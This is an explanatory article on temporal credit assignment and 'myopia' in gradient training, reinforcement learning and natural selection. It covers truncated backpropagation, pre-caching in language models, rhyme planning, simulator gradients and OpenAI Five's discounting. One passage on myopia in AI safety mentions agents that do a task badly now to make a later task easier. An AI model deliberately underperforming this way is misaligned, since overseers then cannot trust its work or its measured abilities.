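# How backpropagation, reinforcement learning and natural selection assign credit over time

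## What it means for learning or evolution to be short-sighted

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a later result. A chess player who loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 12, and the loss alone does not show where. Any process that improves an agent's behaviour faces this problem, including neural network training and natural selection. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who raised it in 1961. The survey points out that most real decision problems take a long time to complete and give feedback late, with little indication of its cause.

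Gradient training (the usual way to train neural networks) and natural selection are both often called short-sighted, or "myopic". People use the word in several senses, and a process can be myopic in one sense without being myopic in the others.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical score of its own behaviour. The agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and the rule it uses to choose them is its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. After an action the agent may receive a reward, a positive or negative number that the designer assigns to good and bad events. An episode is a stretch of experience that the designer scores as a unit and treats as separate from all others, such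 as one game of chess. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a decision, often with later rewards counted for less. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

Most current methods train by taking a great many gradient steps. For each parameter, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the score, and how steeply. Each step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that improves the score.

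In natural selection, fitness takes the place of a reward written by a designer. Fitness is an organism's or gene's expected contribution to later generations. In *The Evidence for Evolution*, Rogers (2011) explains that a combination of beak length and depth has high fitness if birds with it leave many descendants. Selection is the process by which heritable traits associated with more descendants become more common. During a drought on Daphne Major, for instance, selection shifted the local finches' beaks towards shapes that could handle the remaining food.

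### Paying 1 now to gain 3 later

Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit now to gain 3 units a hundred steps later. If it doesn't, nothing happens. The units could be calories or points in a game. When both amounts count in full, giving up the unit leaves the agent 3 − 1 = 2 units better off.

This choice is easy for anyone who knows the rule, but a learner starts without knowing it. The agent loses 1 unit at step 0 and gains 3 at step 100. By then it has made a hundred other decisions, any of which might have caused the gain. A learning rule that credits each reward to the latest action would wrongly discourage the action at step 0 and encourage whatever the agent was doing when the 3 units arrived.

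A good result also doesn't show that every decision leading to it was useful. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small problem in which the agent's first move alone determines whether it reaches the rewarded square. In a successful run, every later move counts as optimal but contributes nothing, because the agent will reach the square whatever it does.

Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of rational agents, gives the broadest definition of credit assignment. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) describes someone who approaches a task with a strategy made of interacting pieces, receives some feedback and wants to adjust the strategy accordingly. It defines credit assignment as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements", which covers elections, staff bonuses and evolution. The definition also covers the question of which part of a network deserves credit, which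 Pignatelli and colleagues call structural credit assignment and leave out of their survey to concentrate on time.

Demski illustrates the definition with an old dispute. In the 1970s John Holland, who had recently invented genetic algorithms (programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution), began to build systems out of many small rules. Under an early scheme called the bucket brigade, rules that produced a good output received a kind of money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. But rules that contributed nothing could accumulate money by activating useful ones. A rival camp stopped rewarding individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules, judging each set by its overall performance.

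To favor giving up the 1 unit, a bucket brigade would have to pass credit for the 3 units back along a chain of a hundred steps without losing it. Whole-set scoring would only have to detect that the sets giving up the unit finish 2 units ahead. Demski thinks later inventions made the dispute obsolete, particularly backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate gradients that gave a sound mathematical basis for turning an overall score into feedback for each part of a network. Still, the contrast between crediting parts and judging wholes is a fair first description of how gradient training differs from natural selection.

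### Four things called myopic

An agent can end up refusing the trade of 1 for 3 because of the score, the updates, the search or its own way of deciding.

The scoring horizon is how late a consequence can come and still count toward a policy's or organism's score. Suppose an agent can give up a point for a later gain. If episodes last 50 steps, an agent that does so scores −1 and one that does not scores 0. Even a flawless learning method will then produce an agent that never makes the trade, because the gain comes too late to be scored. If episodes last 200 steps, making the trade scores +2. Nobody sets such a cut-off for natural selection, and it is not obvious where one would fall. Even death is a doubtful boundary, since, as Demski notes, parents and grandparents can give up some offspring of their own to improve the reproductive fitness of their descendants.

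The reach of credit is how far back in time an update can connect a result to the decision that caused it. If the episodes last 200 steps, the 3 units do count, but the learner still has to find out that the payment led to them. Policy gradient methods credit a reward to all the actions that came before it. Demski explains that good actions still get more credit on average, but the estimate is much noisier than it would be if each reward were credited to its true cause.

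Noise can hide the payment's effect. Suppose that each of the hundred steps after the payment also brings +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin. These tosses give the total a standard deviation of √100 = 10, while the payment changes the total by only 2. If the learner compares *n* episodes with the payment and *n* without, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/*n*). It takes about 200 episodes of each kind to bring that down to 1, when the true difference of 2 begins to stand out. With a thousand coin tosses instead of a hundred, it takes about 2,000 of each. A learner can reduce the noise by crediting a reward only to the last 50 actions, say, but this introduces a bias, because the learner then counts the payment's loss of 1 unit but not the 3 units it brings later.

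Natural selection faces a similar statistical problem, but no step in the process links an early sacrifice to the later gain. A heritable trait that leads to such sacrifices tends to spread if it leaves its carriers with more descendants on average. Accidental deaths add random noise, as the coin tosses do.

A greedy search accepts a change only if it improves the score at once, even if a temporary loss would lead to a better design. This greediness concerns the route from one design to the next, not delays within an episode or a life. Rogers pictures fitness as a landscape in which selection always pushes a population uphill. A population that reaches the top of a low hill stays there, possibly for a very long time, because the way to a higher hill leads down through a valley. He finds this "lack of foresight" spectacular and gives anatomical examples. One is the nerve that serves a giraffe's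 voice box, which runs down into the chest, loops around an artery and comes back up. It is 20 feet long, while a direct route would take one foot. The essay *Evolution is opportunistic and cannot plan ahead* attributes "short-sightedness" to evolution in the same sense.

The running example has a valley of this kind if the agent must also return at step 100 to collect its 3 units. The agent then needs two habits, giving up 1 unit and returning to collect 3. The first habit alone scores −1, the second alone scores 0, and both together score +2. A greedy search that starts with neither habit and changes one at a time will never add the habit of giving up the unit first, and it gains nothing by adding the habit of returning first.

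Gradient training can adjust both habits gradually, which sometimes helps. Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays and *q* the probability that it returns to collect. The expected score is 3*pq* − *p*. Its slope with respect to *p* is 3*q* − 1, so each gradient step makes the agent pay less often while *q* is below one third. Its slope with respect to *q* is 3*p*, so the agent collects more often as long as it still pays sometimes. The result depends on whether *q* passes one third before *p* reaches zero. If training starts from *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2 and follows the gradient in small steps, the agent ends up always paying and always collecting. If it starts from *p* = *q* = 0.1, the agent ends up never paying. Both runs use the same scoring horizon and exact slopes, and differ only in their starting probabilities.

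In practice neither process is perfectly greedy, so it seems best to treat greediness as a matter of degree. Policy-gradient steps rely on noisy estimates and sometimes go the wrong way. Chance also affects which mutations spread, especially in small populations. Rogers describes an experiment in which Christina Burch and Lin Chao repeatedly cut a population of viruses down to a single individual and let it recover. Within a few dozen repetitions, a harmful mutation had spread through the population. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models how often a population crosses a fitness valley when an easier path is open. In the model, one mutation helps immediately, while another is harmful but opens the way to a larger benefit. How often the population crosses the valley depends, among other things, on the valley's depth and the size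 of the two benefits.

The planning horizon is how far ahead the finished agent considers consequences when it acts. It is a property of the agent, whereas the scoring horizon, the reach of credit and the greediness of the search are properties of the process that produced it. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, applies "myopic" to the planning horizon. Its "time-limited myopic" agents give no weight to future rewards, so they would never do a task badly now to make a later task easier. Such an agent would refuse to give up 1 unit even if it knew for certain that the 3 units would follow.

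### A greedy search that ends in a winter store

An imaginary species of seed-eating bird shows why a greedy search does not necessarily produce a greedy agent.

At first the birds leave a few seeds lying around in October and occasionally find one in January. A mutation then makes some birds push their leftovers under loose bark, where fewer get stolen. Slightly more of these birds survive the winter, and the mutation spreads. A later mutation improves the birds' memory for hiding places, and another makes them hide more seeds. Each change raises fitness as soon as it appears, so the population never has to pass through a less fit stage. The search is completely greedy, but it still produces a bird that gives up food in October so that it can eat in January.

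Seed hiding could evolve because fitness covered a long enough period to include its benefits. A bird that starves in January raises no chicks in spring, so its fitness already reflected what it did in October. Selection didn't have to link a particular seed to a particular meal, because families that hid more seeds had more survivors.

The bird itself might expect a hard winter and hide seeds to prepare for it, or it might hide them as a fixed reaction to shortening days, without expecting anything. Its behaviour would look the same in an ordinary year. Researchers could try to tell the two explanations apart by keeping birds where they have learned that food is plentiful all winter, since a bird that stores seeds because it expects hunger should then store fewer. Behaviour that helps an animal months later is some evidence that the animal plans far ahead, but it is not proof.

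A far-sighted search can also produce a short-sighted agent. If the search scores episodes that end after 50 steps, then even if it crosses every valley and finds the best possible policy, the agent will never give up a reward of 1 to gain a reward of 3 that arrives after step 50.

### Where the question comes from

Demski's essay is mainly about how learning to act differs from learning to predict. After a wrong prediction, a learner receives the right answer, so it can tell which way to adjust. After an action, it observes only what followed, not what the alternatives would have brought. Demski suspected that a learner that acts therefore has to learn to predict first, for instance by estimating future reward, and then use those predictions to improve its actions.

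Demski describes evolution as a counterexample, because the reproductive success of each genome supplies the direction of improvement without any prediction. But this feedback doesn't help individual animals learn during their lives, since it "requires them to die". He adds that "evolution seems myopic", but says that the matter is complicated and doesn't specify in which senses. He considers evolution compatible with the idea that any gradients we can actually get will favour myopic solutions. In *Partial Agency*, an earlier essay in the same series, he suggested that selection processes favour limited kinds of agency by default.

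He labelled the essay "slightly crazy" and described this part of it as intuitive and conjectural, and "compatible with" is a modest claim. How much the remark supports depends on what he meant by "myopic", which he left open. If evolution is myopic because populations get stuck on low hills, that helps to explain the giraffe's nerve, but not how far ahead a giraffe plans. "Myopic solutions", however, sounds like a description of finished agents. To infer that the agents are myopic because the process is, we would need to know what counts in the score, how well each process connects late results to early decisions, and what kind of agent it produces.

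Likewise, gradient training might have a shorter scoring horizon than natural selection and still produce agents that plan further ahead, or the reverse. How far ahead the resulting agents plan matters most for behaviour, so the question is whether gradient training or evolution produces agents that plan further ahead.

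## Backpropagation through time: networks that must use what they saw earlier

Suppose a network reads a list of numbers one at a time and has to report, at step 100, the number it read at step 0. If the report is wrong, the fault may lie in how the network stored the number a hundred steps earlier. Backpropagation through time uses calculus to find the correction. It follows the chain of derivatives from the error back through every intermediate step, and one run is enough to compute the exact slope of the error for that run.

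### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent network carries a memory forward from each step to the next. In the simplest kind, the memory is a single number, *h*. At each step the network multiplies the old memory by a weight *w* and adds the new input *u*, multiplied by another weight *v*:

hₜ = w·hₜ₋₁ + v·uₜ

Training has to set *w*, which controls how long the memory lasts, and *v*, which controls how strongly a new input enters it. To calculate the gradient, we first "unroll" the network, which means writing out steps 0 to 100 as one long chain with a copy of the network at each step. All the copies share the same *w* and *v*. A small change in the memory at one step changes the memory at the next step by *w* times as much, the memory two steps later by *w*² times as much, and so on. Adding up the effects of *v* through all the copies gives the slope of the final error *E*:

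dE/dv = dE/dh₁₀₀ × (u₁₀₀ + w·u₉₉ + w²·u₉₈ + … + w¹⁰⁰·u₀)

The last term carries the credit back to step 0. If *w* is 0.9, its factor is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the last few inputs determine almost the whole gradient. If *w* is 1.05, the factor is about 130 and the oldest inputs dominate the gradient. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

Real networks have a memory of many numbers and usually pass it through a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps each number between −1 and 1. Each step-to-step derivative is then a table of numbers, called a Jacobian matrix, instead of the single number *w*. The gradient is still a sum of contributions from each earlier step, and Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write each contribution with a product of these matrices. They show that with tanh, the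 long-range contributions shrink exponentially if the largest eigenvalue of the memory's weight matrix (roughly, the most by which it can stretch the memory) is below 1. An eigenvalue above 1 is necessary for the gradient to explode, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

A vanishing gradient is accurate. With *w* at 0.9, only 0.00003 of the original number is left in the memory by step 100, so storing it a little more strongly would make almost no difference. Pascanu and colleagues point out that the same is true of larger networks, where a vanishing derivative means the later memory no longer depends on the earlier one. This makes long-range memory hard to learn from scratch, because the benefit of remembering barely affects the gradient until the network already remembers a little.

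An exploding gradient can throw the weights far from the region where training was making progress. Pascanu and colleagues trained a network whose state was a single number to reach a target after 50 steps, and plotted its error for different weights. The plot has a steep wall, and an ordinary gradient step taken there causes such a jump. Their remedy was gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its overall size exceeds a threshold. Clipping keeps the steps small but can't restore a contribution that has vanished. Penalising large weights also prevents explosions, but it forces any stored information to fade exponentially.

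The best-known remedy for vanishing gradients is a different kind of network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Its memory cells pass their contents to the next step with a fixed weight of one, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains. Credit passing back through such a cell is multiplied by one at each step, so it can travel across many steps without shrinking.

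### Cutting the chain

Backpropagation through time also uses a lot of computer memory. A straightforward implementation stores every intermediate step, so a sequence of *N* steps needs about *N* times the storage of a single forward pass, as Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradients are Not All You Need*. For long sequences, programmers therefore often propagate errors back through only a limited number of steps. *A Critical Review* credits this method, truncated backpropagation through time, to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

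Suppose the cut falls between steps 50 and 51. The network still carries its memory across the cut, but the training program treats the value carried into step 51 as a fixed number. The sum in brackets then ends at w⁴⁹·u₅₁. It has no term for step 0, so step 0 receives exactly zero credit, whatever the value of *w*. More data can help a learner detect a weak signal, but it can't help here because there is no signal.

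The cut limits which behaviour training can reward directly, but the trained network may still remember over longer gaps. If training on gaps of up to 50 steps moves *w* close to 1, for example, the memory will also last for 100 steps.

### How attention shortens the path

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a series of hidden states for each one, instead of compressing the past into a single memory that it rewrites at every step. At each position, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to the earlier positions and combines information from them in those proportions. Position 100 can therefore use information directly from position 0.

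Credit travels back along the same path. If position 100 attends to position 0 with a weight of 0.3, the derivative along that direct path contains a factor of 0.3 rather than a product of a hundred factors. But an attention weight near zero lets almost no credit through, and credit can't go back beyond the start of the training sequence.

A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position, and each position has its own loss, a number that measures how bad its prediction was. But the computation at position *i* also affects the losses at all later positions that read from it. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) splits the gradient into a part that improves the prediction of the next token and a part that improves the information that later positions read from position *i*. So a model trained only on next-token prediction still gets credit for helping later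 predictions, at least in its internal computation.

### Training with the future-directed gradient blocked

In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much this credit matters by removing it. In their "myopic training", later positions still read the hidden states of earlier ones, but the training program treats those states as fixed, so the loss at position 50 gives credit only to computation done at position 50. In this report's terms, myopic training shortens the reach of credit and leaves the score unchanged.

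"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests two explanations of why early hidden states are useful later. One is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because it will help with a later one. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching, so the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary models measures how much pre-caching matters.

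Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which it helps to prepare for later positions. At each position the model receives a random number *x* and the result of a coin toss. On tails it only has to output *x*. On heads it has to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten positions. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small model, but it can easily compute one at each position and add them up when the toss is heads.

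When the coin always came up heads, ordinary training reached an error of 0.0074, while myopic training reached 1.26, no better than a model that always outputs zero. When heads came up only once in a hundred tosses, the errors (scaled to allow for the rarity of heads) were 0.096 for ordinary training and 1.10 for myopic training. Any given sine then had about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed, but the models given ordinary training still learned to compute it in advance.

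The results on real text were much less dramatic. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. They also trained a version that could use only the current token, to measure how much the earlier text helps.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

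Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or about 94%. Nearly all of GPT-2's gain from context therefore remains when training gives no credit for helping later positions, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Preparing for later tokens also does little harm to the ordinary model's prediction of the next one. When Wu and colleagues trained another model to concentrate on the next token, and gave it the ordinary model's hidden states for the earlier text, its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

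Larger models seem to rely more on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia models had gone through ordinary training before the experiment, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what they had already learned. Even the largest Pythia model is small by current standards, and sequences of 64 tokens leave little room for long-range preparation.

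The need for preparation also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits and padded the numbers with zeros. The zeros add no information, but they give the model extra positions at which to compute. With padding to ten digits, the ordinary model got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers exactly right. The myopic model's accuracy on the same products fell from 39% to 5% when the padding went from five digits to ten. Computing an answer while reading a filler zero doesn't help predict the next zero, so myopic training doesn't encourage it.

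A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at position 50 may also appear at position 10, even if position 10 receives no credit for helping position 50. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) calls this circuit sharing. To separate it from pre-caching, the study combines myopic training with a model that has one set of weights before a chosen position and another after it, so the early weights can't depend on the later text.

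### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Pre-caching means preparing useful information. The word "planning" usually also covers choosing the next words so that they lead to a particular ending. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of this, because the last word of the second line has to fit both the rhyme and the sentence.

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and those for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

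Lindsey and colleagues altered these features to test whether the model uses them, since activity alone doesn't show that. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and used different words in the middle of the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with the corresponding word. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token.

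This is good evidence that Haiku can plan a line ahead, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest their method may have missed some plans, or that the model sometimes improvises. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes.

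Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, improvises on the poem task for which Haiku planned. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, calling this kind of planning "universal". They altered a model's activity at a single token near the end of the first line, pushing it from one rhyme towards another. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and the words leading up to it.

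They also checked whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending. They deleted the first line and the final rhyme word, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely.

Some of the disagreement comes from which positions each study tested. Maar and colleagues could make their change either at the line break or at the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. A change at the last word may simply alter which sound the model has to match, and that would affect the rhyme even in a model that uses the word only when it produces the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested the two positions separately in three families of open models. In the larger models, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the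 line break, but replacing that activity redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line.

So a model can contain information about a future word without using it, and Ma and Rui's results make "universal" look too strong if planning means settling on a rhyme at the line break. The fill-in test still supports the weaker claim that the coming rhyme affects the words before it. Ma and Rui's rhyme words came only about eight tokens after the line break on average, and in ordinary prose their classifiers predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that planning improved with size in the Qwen-3 models, but that planning several tokens ahead was still rare at 14 billion parameters.

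It is also unclear whether the future-directed gradient causes rhyme planning. Poets often have a rhyme in mind when they begin a line, so guessing the rhyme helps to predict the line's first words as well as its last one. A model trained with that gradient blocked might therefore learn to make the same guess. The rhyme studies examined only finished models, so they did not test this. If the guess does come from predicting text that people planned, a model can learn to plan further ahead by imitation, without relying much on credit from later predictions.

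### Where the derivatives stop

During this kind of training, the text is fixed, so the next word stays the same even if the model gives a high probability to the wrong word. Backpropagation can therefore improve what the model computes at an early position, but it can't identify which early word would have led to a better conversation.

This limit applies as soon as an agent has to choose actions. Suppose it pays the 1 unit with probability 0.5, and in one run a random draw makes it pay. A tiny change in the weights might raise the probability to 0.501, but with the same random draw the agent would still pay and get the same score, so the slope of that run's score is zero. A larger change might flip the decision, but then the score jumps, and a jump has no useful derivative either.

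The chain of derivatives breaks again outside the network, because a customer or an ordinary video game doesn't supply derivatives of its responses to the agent's actions. Policy-gradient methods avoid both breaks by using sampled scores, but this makes their gradient estimates noisier. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because poor planning affects the output they are trained on. The paper doesn't test this.

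### Exact gradients through simulated physics

Programmers can sometimes repair the chain of derivatives by building a differentiable simulator, in which the next state of the world is a smooth function of the current state and the agent's action. A training program can then pass the gradient back through the physics as it would through a recurrent network. *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equations and describes the resulting gradients as exact and low in variance.

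In the running example, suppose the agent can pay any amount *a* between 0 and 1 and receives 3*a* a hundred steps later. The score is 3*a* − *a* plus the total of the hundred coin tosses. The tosses don't depend on *a*, so they disappear from the derivative, which is exactly 2 in every run. One run is therefore enough to measure the effect of paying, whereas a learner that could only compare scores needed about 200 episodes with the payment and 200 without it. Cutting the chain halfway would bring back the bias against paying that comes from crediting only the last 50 actions.

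Long simulations often have a worse problem, chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they change the whole outcome. Suppose the payment also slightly disturbs a chaotic part of the simulation, and the disturbance grows by 5% per step. After a hundred steps it is about 130 times as large. The slope in a single run might be 2 plus or minus 130, with the sign depending on chance. Each slope is correct for its own run, and the average is still 2, but reducing the standard error of that average to 1 would take about 17,000 runs. If the disturbance doesn't make the scores more variable, comparing 200 episodes of each kind now takes far less computation.

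Metz and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a curve that has small ripples on the surface of a wide bowl. Narrowing the ripples makes their slopes much steeper without making them taller. A method that measures slopes at single points therefore mostly measures the ripples, but one that compares heights at randomly chosen nearby points is much less affected, because the ripples change the height only slightly.

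They then tested a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Over a few simulation steps, the robot's score changed smoothly with the network's weights. Over more steps, the score became extremely sensitive to the weights, and the variance of the gradient grew exponentially. Averaging over the randomness in the robot's actions smoothed the score, but the gradients from individual runs still varied just as much. With much smaller starting weights, the gradients didn't explode, so the starting weights matter as well as the length of the run.

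Metz and colleagues found no useful policy when they trained the robot by backpropagating through all 400 steps of a run, despite an extensive search over training settings. Gradient clipping didn't help. When they cut the chain at regular intervals, long intervals failed in the same way as the full chain. Short intervals typically produced a robot that lunged a short distance and stayed on its feet. Only a narrow range of intervals in between produced one that walked properly.

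The lunging robot is a clear case of myopia caused by not passing credit back far enough. Every run lasted 400 steps, so the lunging and walking robots had the same scoring horizon. The only difference was how many steps back the program passed the credit.

Defenders of simulator gradients reply that chaos is a property of particular tasks. Suh and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analysed when derivatives beat methods that only compare scores. According to *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), they found that the advantage depends on how smooth the problem is and can reverse when objects collide abruptly. The same paper also gives an example of a long run that does no harm. In a simulation of a chain of springs that hits a wall once and flies away, the spread of the gradients stayed at its 40-step level for as long as the simulation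 ran. A walking robot differs from the chain in that it hits the ground repeatedly.

*Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) argues for using simulator gradients in robot control, on the ground that methods using only sampled scores need far more data. Its test environment, FrankaReach, is a reaching task that the arm can complete without hitting anything. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) revisits Suh and colleagues' question with new experiments.

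Some engineers also soften collisions, so that the force builds up over a short distance instead of appearing all at once, although the robot then trains in slightly wrong physics. Others combine the simulator's gradient with an estimate from sampled scores, and the combined estimate can be less noisy than either alone. Metz and colleagues recommend ignoring the derivatives when the system is chaotic. On the Ant task, a standard policy-gradient method called PPO, which doesn't use the simulator's derivatives, easily outperformed everything they had achieved by backpropagating through the simulator.

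## Discounted returns: OpenAI Five and the game of Dota 2

A tiny change to a network's weights rarely alters a sampled action, but it does alter that action's probability. Policy gradient methods therefore differentiate the probabilities of the agent's actions and treat the score of each run as a plain number, so they need no derivatives from the game.

### How REINFORCE credits an action

Write P(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces a particular run τ, and R(τ) for the return of that run. The expected return *J* is the sum of P(τ) × R(τ) over all possible runs. When a parameter θ changes, only the probabilities change. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so the slope is

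dJ/dθ = Σ P(τ) × R(τ) × d log P(τ)/dθ

This is an average over runs, which means that an agent can estimate it by playing. The probability of a run is a long product: the probability of the agent's first action, times the probability of the world's response, and so on. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the world's responses don't contain θ, so their derivatives are zero and only the agent's own choices remain:

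dJ/dθ = average over runs of Σₜ Gₜ × d log π(aₜ|sₜ)/dθ

Here π(aₜ|sₜ) is the policy's probability of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, and Gₜ is the return from step *t* onwards. Gₜ excludes earlier rewards because the action can't affect them. REINFORCE, Ronald Williams's 1992 algorithm, follows this formula directly. After each episode it raises the log-probability of each action taken in proportion to the return that followed, or lowers it if that return was negative.

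In the running example, suppose the agent pays with probability *p*, the standard sigmoid (S-shaped) function of θ. A run in which it pays pushes θ by (1 − *p*) times the return, and a run in which it doesn't pay pushes θ by −*p* times the return. At *p* = 0.5, paying brings 2 units and pushes θ up by 1, while not paying brings nothing and leaves θ unchanged. The average push is 0.5, which equals the slope of the expected score with respect to θ.

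REINFORCE also credits the hundred decisions between the payment and the gain, but these errors cancel on average. If the agent takes some irrelevant action with probability *p*, the 3 units raise that action's log-odds by 3(1 − *p*) in the fraction *p* of runs where the agent takes it and lower them by 3*p* in the rest, so the average change is zero. Programmers reduce the noise that remains in single runs partly by subtracting a learned estimate of the expected return and partly by discounting.

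### Effective horizon and half-life

The discounted return multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Two common measures express γ as a length of time. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of all the weights. The half-life, ln 0.5 / ln γ, is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the half-life is about 69. With γ at 0.98, they are 50 and about 34.

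With γ at 0.99, the 3 units that arrive after a hundred steps are worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1.10 at the time of the choice, so the agent gains by giving up 1 unit to get them. At 0.98 they are worth only 0.40, so it gains by keeping the 1 unit. The break-even point is about 0.989. A large enough reward outweighs any delay, so neither measure of γ is a cut-off. If the delayed gain were 30 units, an agent with γ at 0.98 would also give up the 1 unit.

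Discounting reduces noise because it also shrinks the effect of unrelated later events. Suppose the coin tosses after the payment, each worth +1 or −1, go on for 20,000 steps instead of a hundred. The table shows how many runs of each kind, with and without the payment, a learner needs before the difference between them is twice its standard error.

| γ | Difference made by paying | Standard deviation from the tosses | Runs of each kind |
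|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | 141 | 40,000 |
| 0.999 | +1.71 | 22 | 1,400 |
| 0.99 | +0.10 | 7 | 41,000 |
| 0.98 | −0.60 | 5 | 500, for the wrong answer |

A mild discount reduces the data needed for learning almost thirtyfold. A stronger one removes more noise but also most of the signal. With a discount factor of 0.98, more data only reinforces the learner's false conclusion that paying is a mistake.

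### Twenty thousand decisions per game

The best-known test of discounting over long delays is OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five "heroes" fight over a map, collect gold to become stronger, and try to destroy the other team's main building. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe the system in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent chooses an action roughly every 0.13 seconds, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game. For comparison, they give the usual length of a chess game as 80 moves and of a Go game as 150.

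OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, starting from random parameters. Its network was a large LSTM, and the training program cut off backpropagation through time after 16 steps. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) points out that the system learned to play hour-long games even though derivatives travelled back only 2.1 seconds. Assigning credit over longer periods depended on the returns. The program used PPO rather than plain REINFORCE and processed the games in pieces of about 34 seconds, so consequences beyond the end of a piece affected the credit for a decision through learned estimates of future reward.

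OpenAI lengthened the horizon as the agent improved. In an announcement of a preliminary version, OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 and noted, for comparison, that the longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. The final agent's effective horizon grew from one minute to 14 minutes.

| Version of OpenAI Five | γ | Effective horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
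| June 2018, start of training | 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds |
| June 2018, end of training | 0.9997 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Final agent, 2019 | 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Experiment that rewarded only the result | 0.99996 | 1 hour | 42 minutes |

Even a 14-minute horizon is short compared with a whole game. At the opening, a win 45 minutes away has 4% of its full weight with that horizon, and less than a millionth with a three-minute horizon. But OpenAI also rewarded the agent for gold, experience, damage to buildings and other things that good players value. Most decisions therefore affected its reward within minutes, and it didn't have to learn its opening from the final result.

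The designers also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that falls by 40% every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their reward late in the game. This factor acts as a second discount. The final γ alone halves the weight of a given amount of gold about every ten minutes, and the two together halve it about every six.

### What a longer horizon changed

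To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent, up to the longest horizons tried, between 6 and 12 minutes. The gains were smaller at the longest horizons. They conclude that their method could assign credit accurately over such periods.

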